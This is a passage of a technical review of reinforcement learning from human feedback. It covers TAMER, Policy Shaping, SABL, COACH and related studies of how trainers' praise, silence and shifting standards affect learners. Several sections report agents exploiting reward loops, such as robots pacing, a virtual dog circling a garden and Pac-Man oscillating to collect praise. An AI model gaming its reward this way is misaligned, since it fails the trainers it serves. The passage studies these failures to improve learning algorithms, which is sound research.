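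A bias towards carrying on can also go unnoticed if the test task rewards it. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, therefore includes two that differ only in reward. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or leave early through a third. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a learner that always carries on, or always leaves, does well in one and badly in the other.

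Far-sighted agents can still circle instead of finishing when their rewards are learned from comparisons. Comparisons between clips of equal length show only differences in reward, so they don't determine its overall level. If the fitted rewards happen to be high, a loop can have a positive total even though no rater was generous.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied this with computer-generated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that summed the learned scores over time with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the total score of the best loop predicted which agent would do better. When that total was positive, the summing agent never finished, which hurt it in tasks where finishing was right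 and helped it in tasks where finishing was wrong.

Their partial remedy is to include clips that run past the end of the task, with every step after the end fixed at 0 to give the scores a common zero point. Ideally, the best action in each state would score 0 and every other action less, so that no loop could have a positive total. The extra clips moved the scores closer to that ideal but did not reach it. Another common precaution is to make every run the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, so that finishing early cannot cut off the reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper from the same line of work, recommends that researchers who do this explain how it changes which behaviour counts as best.

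Knox and colleagues also apply the argument to chatbots. The usual γ of 1 applies only within a single response. Training doesn't count rewards from later turns of the conversation, so γ is effectively 0 between turns, and the model has the same protection as a myopic learner. Developers who train a model on the total score of a whole conversation would lose that protection and would have to decide what value to assign to the end of a conversation.

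Subtracting the average reward is the most relevant later idea for agents that plan locally in continuing tasks. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows why a surplus of reward makes learning harder. In one of its examples, the average reward is 1 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the three states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Only the small differences matter for choosing an action, but the learner has to estimate the shared 100 separately for every state, and errors in those estimates can hide the differences. If the learner keeps a running average of its rewards and subtracts it from each one, the values shrink to about 1, −1 and 0.

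Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested this on a larger scale by adding 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. With centring, the added 100 no longer lowered performance.

Centring might help with the trap that caught aVI-TAMER. A robot pacing in the corridor earns 0.4 per step on average. Subtracting this average makes a forward step worth +0.6 and a backward step −0.6, so the lap totals zero and unvisited places, with a value of 0, no longer look worse. But neither centring study used human trainers, and a person's generosity varies, unlike the added 100. Centring is also unsafe in episodic tasks, where subtracting a constant can change which plan is best. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai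 and Gombolay (2025) did start from trainers' generosity, and tried turning some of the trainers' praise into criticism at random.

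## Rewards given as messages and as guidance

Some of the praise in Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game, had nothing to do with what the robot had just done. Thomaz and colleagues checked which objects the players had attached their messages to. Fifteen of the 18 players sent at least one positive message about the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. These messages were the clearest evidence, because an empty bowl or tray on the shelf gave players nothing to reward, so they were presumably asking the robot to pick it up. For eight players, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the object Sophie had used last.

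The instructions had described every message as feedback, but many players said in interviews that they had clicked on objects to show Sophie what to use next. Others said they never understood how the robot interpreted the clicks, so some of the eight may have been confused rather than giving guidance, though guidance more likely explains why so many people praised an empty bowl.

Sophie's program could not use this advice. After each action, a Q-learning agent revises its estimate Q of that action's long-term value:

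Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate, the share of the error that the agent corrects each time, which was 0.3 for Sophie. Suppose the robot has just picked up the spoon and put it down again, and a player sends +1 about the bowl, meaning "now take the bowl". If all the estimates start at 0, the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0, while the value of putting down the spoon rises to 0.3, even though that move was wasted. The same problem occurs with a TAMER agent, because it also credits feedback to moves it has already made.

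### Separate channels for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal then added a separate channel for guidance. Players could right-click an object to direct Sophie's attention to it, which narrowed the choice of next action. In the experiments in Thomaz's thesis, an expert first trained 20 agents with and without this channel, following a strict protocol designed to show its maximum benefit. Ordinary players then trained Sophie with and without it. Guidance helped in both cases, and Thomaz and colleagues report significant improvements on several measures. But guidance also gives the robot new information, so these gains don't show how much harm the misdirected rewards had been doing.

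Players also adjusted their guidance when they could see how uncertain the robot was. In another version, Sophie looked at the objects it might use before choosing an action. Players gave this version less guidance when it had few options, and more when it had many, than players gave the version that did not look first.

Thomaz and Breazeal also tried giving trainers the separate button for motivation. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports that trainers who had it used the ordinary feedback channel less for encouragement, which suggests that some of their extra reward had been meant to motivate the learner.

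In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that negative feedback expresses both a judgement of the last action and a wish about what should happen next. This is why Sophie responds to red messages by undoing its last action. The robot first lowers its estimate for the action, then returns to the previous state, where it can immediately use the new estimate and try something else. The method works only for reversible actions, so it can't undo mixing eggs into a batter.

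*Interaction in reinforcement learning reduces the need for finely tuned hyperparameters* describes a learner that asks a teacher whether its last action was good. If the answer is no, it undoes the action and chooses another. This learner reached its goal in fewer steps overall and learned faster than one without a teacher.

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a way for the trainer to give feedback before the agent acts. The agent shows what it intends to do, and the trainer can approve or disapprove using two extra buttons. TAMER learns from these presses in the same way as from ordinary ones. This lets the trainer steer the next action without accidentally rewarding the last one.

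### Reinforcement or communication

Even when a trainer's feedback clearly concerns the last action, it may not be a reward in the sense that a reinforcement learner assumes. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two hypotheses about how people use rewards and punishments. Under the first, people provide incentives and expect the learner to seek as much reward as possible. Under the second, they send signals and expect the learner to work out which behaviour they want. For example, a toddler who gets a sweet for using the toilet could conclude that toilets are a good source of sweets, or that the parents want the toilet to be used.

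Each hypothesis assumes a different kind of learner. The first learner is an ordinary reinforcement learner that treats the trainer's feedback as its reward:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

Here fₜ is the trainer's feedback at step t, and the maximum is over the actions the learner could take next. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest Q.

The second learner considers every policy the trainer might be trying to teach. Write π* for one of these policies and h for the history of states, actions and feedback so far. By Bayes' rule,

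P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

P(π*) is the probability of the policy before any feedback. Each of the other terms is the probability that a trainer who wanted π* would have given that feedback to that action. For each action available in a state, the learner adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend it, then takes the action with the highest total. Ten rewards for the same step make this learner more confident that the step is right, but give it no reason to go back and repeat the step.

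*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to think that people also learn from what a reward communicates. In its hypothetical example, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences, and the praise stops after graduation. A pure reward-maximiser would eventually lose interest in writing clearly, but the student carries on because the praise taught them that clear writing was worth doing.

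### Teaching a dog to walk round a garden

The two hypotheses make different predictions about positive circuits. A trainer who uses rewards as incentives should avoid creating these circuits, or at least remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, whereas a trainer who uses rewards as signals has no reason to notice them. The 2019 experiments tested this with a virtual dog on a grid of nine squares. The dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice, without entering the garden that covers the four squares at the bottom right.

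Suppose an accurate trainer gives +1 for every right move and −1 for every wrong one. The dog takes the first three correct steps, turns down into the garden, takes another step through it and then steps out onto the starting square. Four of these moves, including the exit from the garden, earn +1 and two earn −1, so the lap earns a net +2. The dog can therefore gain reward by circling even when its trainer misses nothing and has no positive bias, whereas the robot in the corridor could do so only because its trainer missed most of its backward steps.

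The first experiment measured feedback on isolated moves. Forty people, recruited online, watched 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move on the grid. After each move, participants gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, no response and praise in between. They also judged whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing at all.

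Of the 39 people whose data Ho and colleagues could use, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive circuit. This count weighs treats against scoldings using each trainer's own judgement of what the dog would prefer, rather than the experimenters' view. On average, the lap through the garden earned 1.2 points, where praise was worth 0.5 and treats 1.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people thought of treats and shocks as incentives but of praise and scolding as messages. They recruited another 80 people and gave half of them a scale with only physical rewards and punishments and the other half a scale with only verbal ones. Thirty-six of the 40 people in the first group produced a circuit, as did 35 of the 40 in the second.

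However, only 15 of the 39 trainers marked each move as right or wrong, roughly as the communication model predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even a step backwards, which neither hypothesis predicted. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it which way to go. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the incentive hypothesis than for any particular account of what trainers mean to communicate.

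The second set of experiments tested whether the circuits disappear as a learner improves. Forty people (37 after exclusions) each trained one dog for eight game days. They believed they were teaching it, but the dog followed a script and improved whatever they did. On the last day it walked the lap through the garden, and the trainers still gave it a positive total, averaging 0.67. Another 41 people trained a dog that walked the route perfectly for seven days before taking the same lap. Their average total was lower, at 0.19, and not significantly different from zero, though they still gave positive feedback for the individual correct steps on the path.

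This weakens the case somewhat, since rewards that keep falling might eventually remove the circuit. But a trainer who wanted to remove it could have removed it much sooner by rewarding only the last step or punishing steps in the garden more heavily.

In the third set, the learners responded to the feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each. Each person trained one of six learning programs for ten game days. Four programs maximised reward. Two of them learned by trial and error and two planned with a map of the grid, and each pair had one program with neutral starting expectations and one with optimistic ones. The other two programs used the Bayesian method, with different starting beliefs about what the trainer might want. In one version the dog made a random move a fifth of the time, and in another it never did. In the third version, the learner was a four-year-old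 boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

By the end, trainers had taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. They were much more successful at getting the Bayesian learners to the goal than the reward-maximisers, which tended to walk about on the path collecting praise. In all three versions, the programs that planned with a map did worse overall than those that learned by trial and error, although planning makes a program better at maximising reward.

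The trainers did not remove the circuits after the learners exploited them. They gave reward-maximisers no less reward for the intermediate steps than they gave Bayesian learners. In the first version, they gave more to the programs that planned than to those that learned by trial and error. All six programs learned the route when Ho and colleagues replaced the people with a simulated trainer that rewarded only reaching the goal and punished wrong moves, so the task was teachable.

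Knox and Stone's trainers, by contrast, did punish more when their robots were far-sighted. The two results are compatible because Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of reward and punishment, whereas Ho and colleagues looked at the rewards for correct steps, which a trainer would have to reduce. A circling robot makes more mistakes to punish, so the overall balance can shift even if those rewards stay the same.

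Trainers may also have seen that something was wrong without knowing how to fix it. They had only ten short game days to work out how an unfamiliar program learns, and they may have tried to provide good incentives and failed. The explanation matters less to a designer than the habit, since a program that treats the feedback as reward will fail in either case.

### Policy Shaping

If people send signals, a program can treat their feedback as evidence about the right policy. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, do this with an algorithm called Advise. It counts how often the trainer has called an action right in a given state and subtracts the number of times the trainer has called it wrong. If the difference is Δ and the trainer's labels are correct with probability C, then

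P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" makes the probability 80 per cent and a second raises it to 94 per cent. Two "wrongs" lower it to 6 per cent. At C = 0.5 the labels are worthless, and the probability stays at 50 per cent however many the trainer gives. (A second version of the formula adds the assumption that only one action is right in each state, so praise for one action counts against the others.)

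The agent also learns from the game's score. For each action, Advise multiplies the probability from the trainer's labels by the probability from the agent's experience, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Feedback is therefore never added to the rewards, and the agent can't gain reward by repeating a loop of actions that earns praise.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer so they could control how often it gave feedback and how accurate the feedback was. With perfect feedback after every move, Advise learned faster than three methods that converted the feedback into numerical rewards. When the feedback was 80 per cent accurate and came after half the moves, Advise was the best of the four in Frogger but not in Pac-Man. In every test it performed close to or better than an agent without a trainer, while each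 of the other methods did worse than that agent at least once. When the program added the feedback to the game's reward, Pac-Man sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost came near.

Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.55, the feedback brought almost no benefit. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but a program that treats every label as correct can settle on a bad action if the trainer gives too few labels to correct an early mistake.

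Cederborg and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 human teachers, who watched recorded games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The program assumed the teachers were right 70 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 games on the first board, agents averaged 426 points without feedback, 444 with feedback from a simulated teacher and 462 with feedback from people. On the second board, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

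People did better than the simulated teacher because they could recognise several good ways to play, while the simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as a mistake. Although people were less consistent, their feedback contained information that a more rigid evaluator would have lost.

Policy Shaping still attaches each label to the last action, so it misinterprets guidance just as TAMER does. It also assumes that a trainer is right about each action more often than wrong. If a kind trainer praises a clumsy move more often than she criticises it, Δ keeps growing and the agent becomes increasingly certain that the move is correct.

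### What silence means

The teachers in Cederborg and colleagues' study gave no feedback after 30 per cent of the moves. Advise ignores these cases, as TAMER does. But when a trainer praises nearly every good move and rarely punishes a bad one, silence is strong evidence that the move was bad.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, sorted trainers by whether they usually responded to right moves, wrong moves, both or neither. The most common style was to reward right moves and mostly ignore wrong ones. They counted 125 trainers who did this, 93 who usually responded to both, six who mostly punished and three who rarely responded at all. These add up to 227, but only 169 people took part in the two studies, so the count probably includes some people more than once.

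Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε. When she thinks a move is right, she withholds her reward with probability μ⁺, and when she thinks it is wrong, she withholds her punishment with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

after a right move: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

after a wrong move: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

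A trainer who rarely punishes might have ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. She would then be silent with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a right move and 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 after a wrong one.

Now suppose a virtual dog can move in four directions, only one of which is right, and it has no idea which. It moves up, and the trainer does nothing. Before the silence, the chance that "up" was right was 25 per cent. Bayes' rule gives

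P(up is right | silence) = (0.25 × 0.14) / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) = 0.035 / 0.68 ≈ 0.05

The dog has learned from its mistake although nobody punished it. The chance that it repeats the mistake has fallen to 5 per cent, and the chance of each other direction has risen to about 32 per cent.

Silence from a different trainer can mean the opposite. If she usually punishes wrong moves and rarely rewards right ones, μ⁺ and μ⁻ swap values, and her silence raises the chance that "up" is right from 25 to 67 per cent. If she responds equally often to right and wrong moves, her silence leaves that chance at 25 per cent.

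Loftin and colleagues tested SABL with people who taught a virtual dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. They compared it with a TAMER-like program that ignored silence and with another that counted silence as a reward of 0. SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, against 17 and 19 per cent for the other two.

Real trainers don't state their style, so Loftin and colleagues built a version called I-SABL, which infers it. Once explicit feedback has shown which move is right in one situation, the program can compare the trainer's responses to right and wrong moves there. If she rewarded the right ones and ignored the wrong ones, her silence elsewhere probably means "wrong" too. In a second study, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. The two learned the first three-quarters of the task about equally fast, which would make sense if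 I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can identify the trainer's style.

A simulation on a larger grid shows what happens when a learner assumes the wrong style. The figures are the average number of steps before the agent identified the policy the simulated trainer wanted:

| Trainer's actual style | SABL assumes balanced | SABL assumes mostly rewards | SABL assumes mostly punishes | I-SABL infers the style |
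|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 47 | 67 | 66 | 44 |
| Mostly rewards | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs | 69 |
| Mostly punishes | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 | 76 |

A trainer who rarely punishes hinders the learner fairly little if it knows her style. If the learner assumes she mostly punishes, it treats her silence after each mistake as approval and usually never learns the task.

Instructions can't easily control what teachers mean by silence. Cederborg and colleagues first collected feedback from teachers without explaining how the program would treat silence. They then told half the teachers that Pac-Man would treat silence as a sign that it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would treat it as a sign that it could have done better. Scores with the first group's new labels fell to 447 and 371 on the two boards, about the same as with the simulated teacher. Scores with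 the second group's labels hardly changed, at 459 and 410.

The program learned best when it treated silence as approval, even when the labels came from teachers who had been told that silence would count as criticism. This seems to contradict Loftin and colleagues' finding that most trainers are silent about mistakes. But the play in the recorded games was much better than random, so assuming every move was good already gave the program an advantage. The same assumption could do harm with a beginner who makes mostly bad moves.

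I-SABL also assumes that a trainer's style stays the same, although the trainers in Ho and colleagues' study gave less reward for correct steps as the dog improved. Suppose the program has learned that a trainer's silence usually means "wrong", with the probabilities used above, and is 95 per cent sure that a move is correct. If the trainer stops praising that move because she takes it for granted, one silence lowers the program's confidence to 76 per cent and a second to 33 per cent.

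## Feedback that changes with the learner's past behaviour

A trainer who stops praising a move once the learner has mastered it is judging the move against what the learner usually does. Such feedback is *policy-dependent*, and TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL all assume that trainers don't give it. MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption by keeping the action the same and changing only the learner's past behaviour.

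### One step, three histories

Participants recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The experimenters told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them what each kind of dog did. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest permitted route.

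Each person then watched three walks and responded to every step on a slider like the one Ho and colleagues used, scored from −50 to 50 with "do nothing" at 0. The dog followed a script. On the first two walks it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. On the third it always took the alright route, so all three groups judged the same step to the left:

| First two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
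|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

People who had watched a bad dog gave significantly more positive feedback than either other group. A fixed feedback function that depends only on the square and the step cannot reproduce this difference.

The experiment gives less evidence of what trainers compare the step with. The alright dog received the lowest mean feedback, though the difference between it and the good dog was not significant. Trainers who compared the step strictly with the dog's recent behaviour should have been neutral about the alright dog, which did the same as before, and harshest with the good dog, which got worse. The alright dog's low mean may be because people lose patience with a mistake they have already punished twice. The label may also have mattered, since someone told that a dog is bad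 may expect little of it before it moves.

The feedback did not affect the dog's behaviour. Three walks are too few to tell whether trainers praise a correct step less as the learner masters it. MacGlashan and colleagues do not say how many people took part.

### The advantage

The quantity that MacGlashan and colleagues propose as a model of this feedback is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

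Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions available in s, weighted by how often the learner chooses each one.

Suppose a learner has three actions in some state, worth 0, 5 and 10, and its behaviour everywhere else stays the same. The advantage of each action then depends only on the learner's habits in that state:

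| What the learner does | V | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always picks the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Picks the worst and the best equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Picks the best nine times in ten, otherwise the worst | 9 | −9 | −4 | +1 |
| Almost always picks the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The table lists three strategies that behaviour analysts teach to trainers. In *policy shaping* (unrelated to the algorithm of the same name), the trainer rewards a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishes it later, so the feedback for the middle action changes from +5 to −5. This gives the learner a direction to improve in even when it is far from the right behaviour.

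With *diminishing returns*, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. Praise for the best action, for example, falls from +10 to 0. The trainer can then gradually stop giving feedback without announcing that training is over. With *differential feedback*, the trainer matches the size of the response to the size of the improvement. A learner that keeps choosing the worst action gets +10 for switching to the best one and +5 for switching to the middle one, so the feedback indicates which improvement matters most.

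However, the advantage cannot exactly describe the feedback people give. Advantages always average zero when weighted by how often the learner takes each action. In the third row, for example, nine rewards of +1 balance one punishment of −9. A trainer who gave exactly the advantage would therefore give as much punishment as reward in total, but nearly all of Knox and Stone's Tetris and car trainers gave more reward than punishment.

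### How COACH learns

COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an ordinary actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place. After feedback f on action a in state s, it changes the numbers θ that define its policy π:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

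Here α is the learning rate, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the extra feedback that more probable actions receive because the learner takes them more often.

If a learner starts with three equally likely actions and a learning rate of 0.05, and uses a common way of turning θ into probabilities, a single +1 raises the chance of the rewarded action from 33.3 to 34.5 per cent. The chances of the other two fall by the same total. The program stores no prediction of how much praise the action will get, so a smaller reward later doesn't count against the action.

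The version for robots has to cope with late and infrequent presses. At each step it does the following:

1. It chooses an action according to the policy.
2. It adds up any feedback that has just arrived, so two quick presses count double.
3. It updates the *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions. It multiplies the old record by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds the action from a few steps ago, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.
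4. It shifts the policy along the whole trace, in proportion to the feedback.

On the robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained, each step lasted 33 milliseconds. Ordinary button presses used λ = 0.95, which gives an action from one second earlier about 21 per cent of the credit. A +4 button used λ = 0.9999, which gives an action from a minute earlier about 83 per cent. The trainer could therefore reward either a single move or a whole sequence.

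COACH provably reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback averages out to

Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any amount that is the same for every action in that state. The advantage meets this condition, and so does the advantage plus a constant. If a generous trainer adds 0.7 to every response, each bonus strengthens whichever action the learner has just taken, and over many choices these pushes cancel out. Over a few dozen presses they may not, and the learner can drift towards whatever it happened to try first.

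Few real trainers could meet the condition. They would have to know the learner's policy, which they can only guess at by watching. They would also have to get the size of each response right, and a key press that counts as +1 or −1 conveys only the direction. The guarantee describes what COACH would do with an ideal trainer, so experiments with people matter more.

### Comparisons with TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning in simulation. The learner had to cross a grid of 40 squares to a goal worth +5, avoiding a row of squares worth −1. A program supplied one of three kinds of feedback, and each combination ran 99 times:

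| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | Learned well | Could fail | Did badly without a trace, reasonably with one |
| Fixed marks, such as +1 for a correct step | Went round in circles to avoid finishing | Did best | Did nearly as well |
| The advantage | Floundered; 14 per cent of runs still bad after 100 attempts | 29 per cent of runs never improved | Did best |

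Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH also handled the other two kinds, which is useful when nobody knows in advance how a trainer will behave. But the simulated trainer calculated the advantage from the learner's actual policy, which no person can see. The test also used a simplified TAMER that added a fraction of each signal to a running total, whereas the usual version corrects a prediction.

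The robot study used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. A co-author used a game controller to train it to perform five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The first three were following the ball, approaching it when it was far away and backing off when it was near, and backing away when it was near and turning away when it was far. COACH learned each of the five behaviours in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the first three.

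The last two behaviours depended on combining lessons. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach and then turn away from each object separately. TAMER lost part of the lesson about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and the robot drifted off course. For the final task, driving to the cylinder, the trainer used the ball as a lure and then pressed +4 to reward the whole journey, but TAMER cannot credit such a long stretch of behaviour.

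MacGlashan and colleagues trace the forgetting to the way TAMER interprets weak praise. In their test, the robot had to stay still whenever the ball was in view and drive forward if it could see only the cylinder. The trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying near the ball, then taught the robot to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

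The single reward was smaller than the burst TAMER had learned to predict, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying until the prediction for driving forward was higher. Diminishing returns can have the same effect, as the three actions worth 0, 5 and 10 show. Early on, TAMER learns to predict +10 for the best action and +5 for the middle one. Once the learner has settled on the best action, the trainer's praise for it shrinks to +1. After enough of these small rewards, the prediction for the best action drops below 5, and TAMER switches to the middle action, whose prediction dates from when the trainer had lower standards.

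This explains convincingly how TAMER can fail, but the study provides little evidence of how often it would. The only trainer had helped to design COACH and deliberately used the strategies that it handles well, including a button that only COACH could use. The trainer also knew which result would favour the new method. An ordinary user who praised every correct move equally might see no difference between the two methods.

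### Neural networks and proofs of convergence

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapts COACH to a neural network that sees only the pixels of the video game Minecraft. A network normally needs far more feedback than a person has the patience to give, so the adapted version, Deep COACH, reuses each piece of feedback. It stores up to ten steps leading up to the feedback and repeatedly trains on random samples of these stored windows. Before training with feedback, it learns to compress the game's images using 10,000 pictures collected without a trainer.

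A further change keeps the probabilities of the different actions close together, so that a few presses are enough to change which action the agent is most likely to take. Plain COACH sometimes gave one action such a high probability that feedback could no longer change the agent's choice. Deep COACH learned to walk to a gold block, and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise, in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 presses. Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, also learned to find the block, but its patrol kept stopping, and in some trials it permanently forgot what it had learned. The trainers were again two of the authors.

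The two trainers' feedback is further evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, since it dwindled as the agent improved and almost stopped once the agent was patrolling correctly. In the block task, most of the feedback came early and was negative, the reverse of the positive bias in Sophie's Kitchen. Both trainers knew how the algorithm worked, so they had less reason to encourage the agent.

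Reusing old button presses can cause problems when feedback depends on the agent's current policy. Deep COACH adjusts for changes in how often the agent chooses an old action, but it leaves the old feedback unchanged. A "good" for the middle action, given when the agent was performing badly, can still push the agent towards that action after the trainer would have started pressing "bad". Arumugam and colleagues saw temporary lapses late in training, which they attributed to updates from the stored windows.

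*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to COACH when the trainer gives feedback other than the advantage. With *reward feedback*, the trainer reports only the immediate reward for an action. With *policy feedback*, she gives 1 if the action matches the behaviour she has in mind and 0 if it doesn't. COACH converges in both cases, but possibly to a bad policy, because it acts as if the discount factor γ were 1.

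In their example, the learner can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for 10 at once. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, going right is better, at 10 against 9, but COACH goes left. Shah and colleagues list advantage feedback in their abstract as a third case in which COACH can go wrong, but in their analysis they accept the original argument that COACH converges with such feedback.

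Their own version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the run began, and lets the trace build up without fading. They prove that under all three kinds of feedback it converges to a local optimum, or at worst to another point where the updates stall. It also did well with each kind in simulations on a grid of 100 squares. In practice, though, late feedback has little effect. At γ = 0.99, on a robot as fast as the TurtleBot, a press ten seconds into a run would move the policy about a twentieth as much as a press at the start.

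E-COACH also brings back the positive circuit. The proof shows that, on average, E-COACH makes the same updates as a standard method for maximising total reward. For policy feedback, that total includes a 1 for every correct step, with no end point, which suits a task that never finishes. In the corridor with the doorway, where finishing ends the run, a 1 for each forward step and a 0 for each backward one would make pacing back and forth worth about 50 at γ = 0.99, compared with 1.99 for walking out. COACH without a trace avoids this because each response affects only one action, but the longer the trace, the more COACH behaves like a learner that tries to maximise total praise.

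Some later systems still treat feedback as a fixed function of state and action. *GUIDE* (2024) trains a neural network to imitate a trainer's scores so that the agent can keep improving after the trainer leaves. The network's only inputs are the state and the action, so if the trainer's standards rise during the session, it can at best average her early and late scores. An action she scored +5 early and −5 late would average to zero.

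*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposes a remedy that leaves the trainer's task unchanged. It assumes that her standards hold steady for about five seconds, and turns the ten scores she gives in that time into 45 pairwise comparisons, allowing for small differences that may not express a preference. It then trains a reward model on these comparisons. For example, if the middle of three actions beats the worst in an early window, and the best beats the middle in a late one, the three end up in the right order even though her scores have shifted. The method never compares early and late behaviour directly, so it relies on actions that appear in both periods to link them.

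### When feedback fades or becomes more frequent

Trainers also change how often they respond. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program, also called Cobot, that spent five months of 2000 in LambdaMOO, an online world where people chatted by text. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or starting a word game, and anyone present could reward or punish it. It took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people.

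Cobot learned the tastes of its keenest trainers even though its average reward fell over the five months, a decline that would normally mean the program was failing. One of these trainers, who gave 594 responses, loved a word game called a roll call, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose it 99 per cent of the time. Even this user gave less feedback as time went on. Isbell and colleagues suggest that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding behaviour they already liked, and that others grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed.

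Li and colleagues report a similar decline in several TAMER studies, where trainers gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness would have the same effect. However, tiredness cannot explain why people in the dog experiment rewarded or punished the same step depending on the dog's earlier behaviour.

In Sophie's Kitchen, the number of rewards per action increased over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected players to give less feedback as they got used to the game. The rate averaged 0.77 overall, and by the third quarter many players were sending about one message for every action. Some said they gave more feedback because they had gradually realised it was helping. This took them time to notice because the robot didn't react at once, and its progress tended to show only when a new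 attempt began.

The two patterns are compatible if people give more feedback while they are finding out that it works and less once they are satisfied. The wording of the instructions also affects how much feedback people give. In one Tetris experiment in *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues told trainers to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the next, they told trainers to press a key if they felt it was necessary, and the trainers gave less feedback.

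According to *Learning Something from Nothing*, withheld feedback is the hardest kind for an algorithm to handle. COACH leaves its behaviour unchanged when feedback is zero, which works if the trainer has stopped responding because she is satisfied. The original TAMER ignores moments without feedback, so it can retain what it has learned if the trainer stops praising altogether, but not if her praise becomes weaker.

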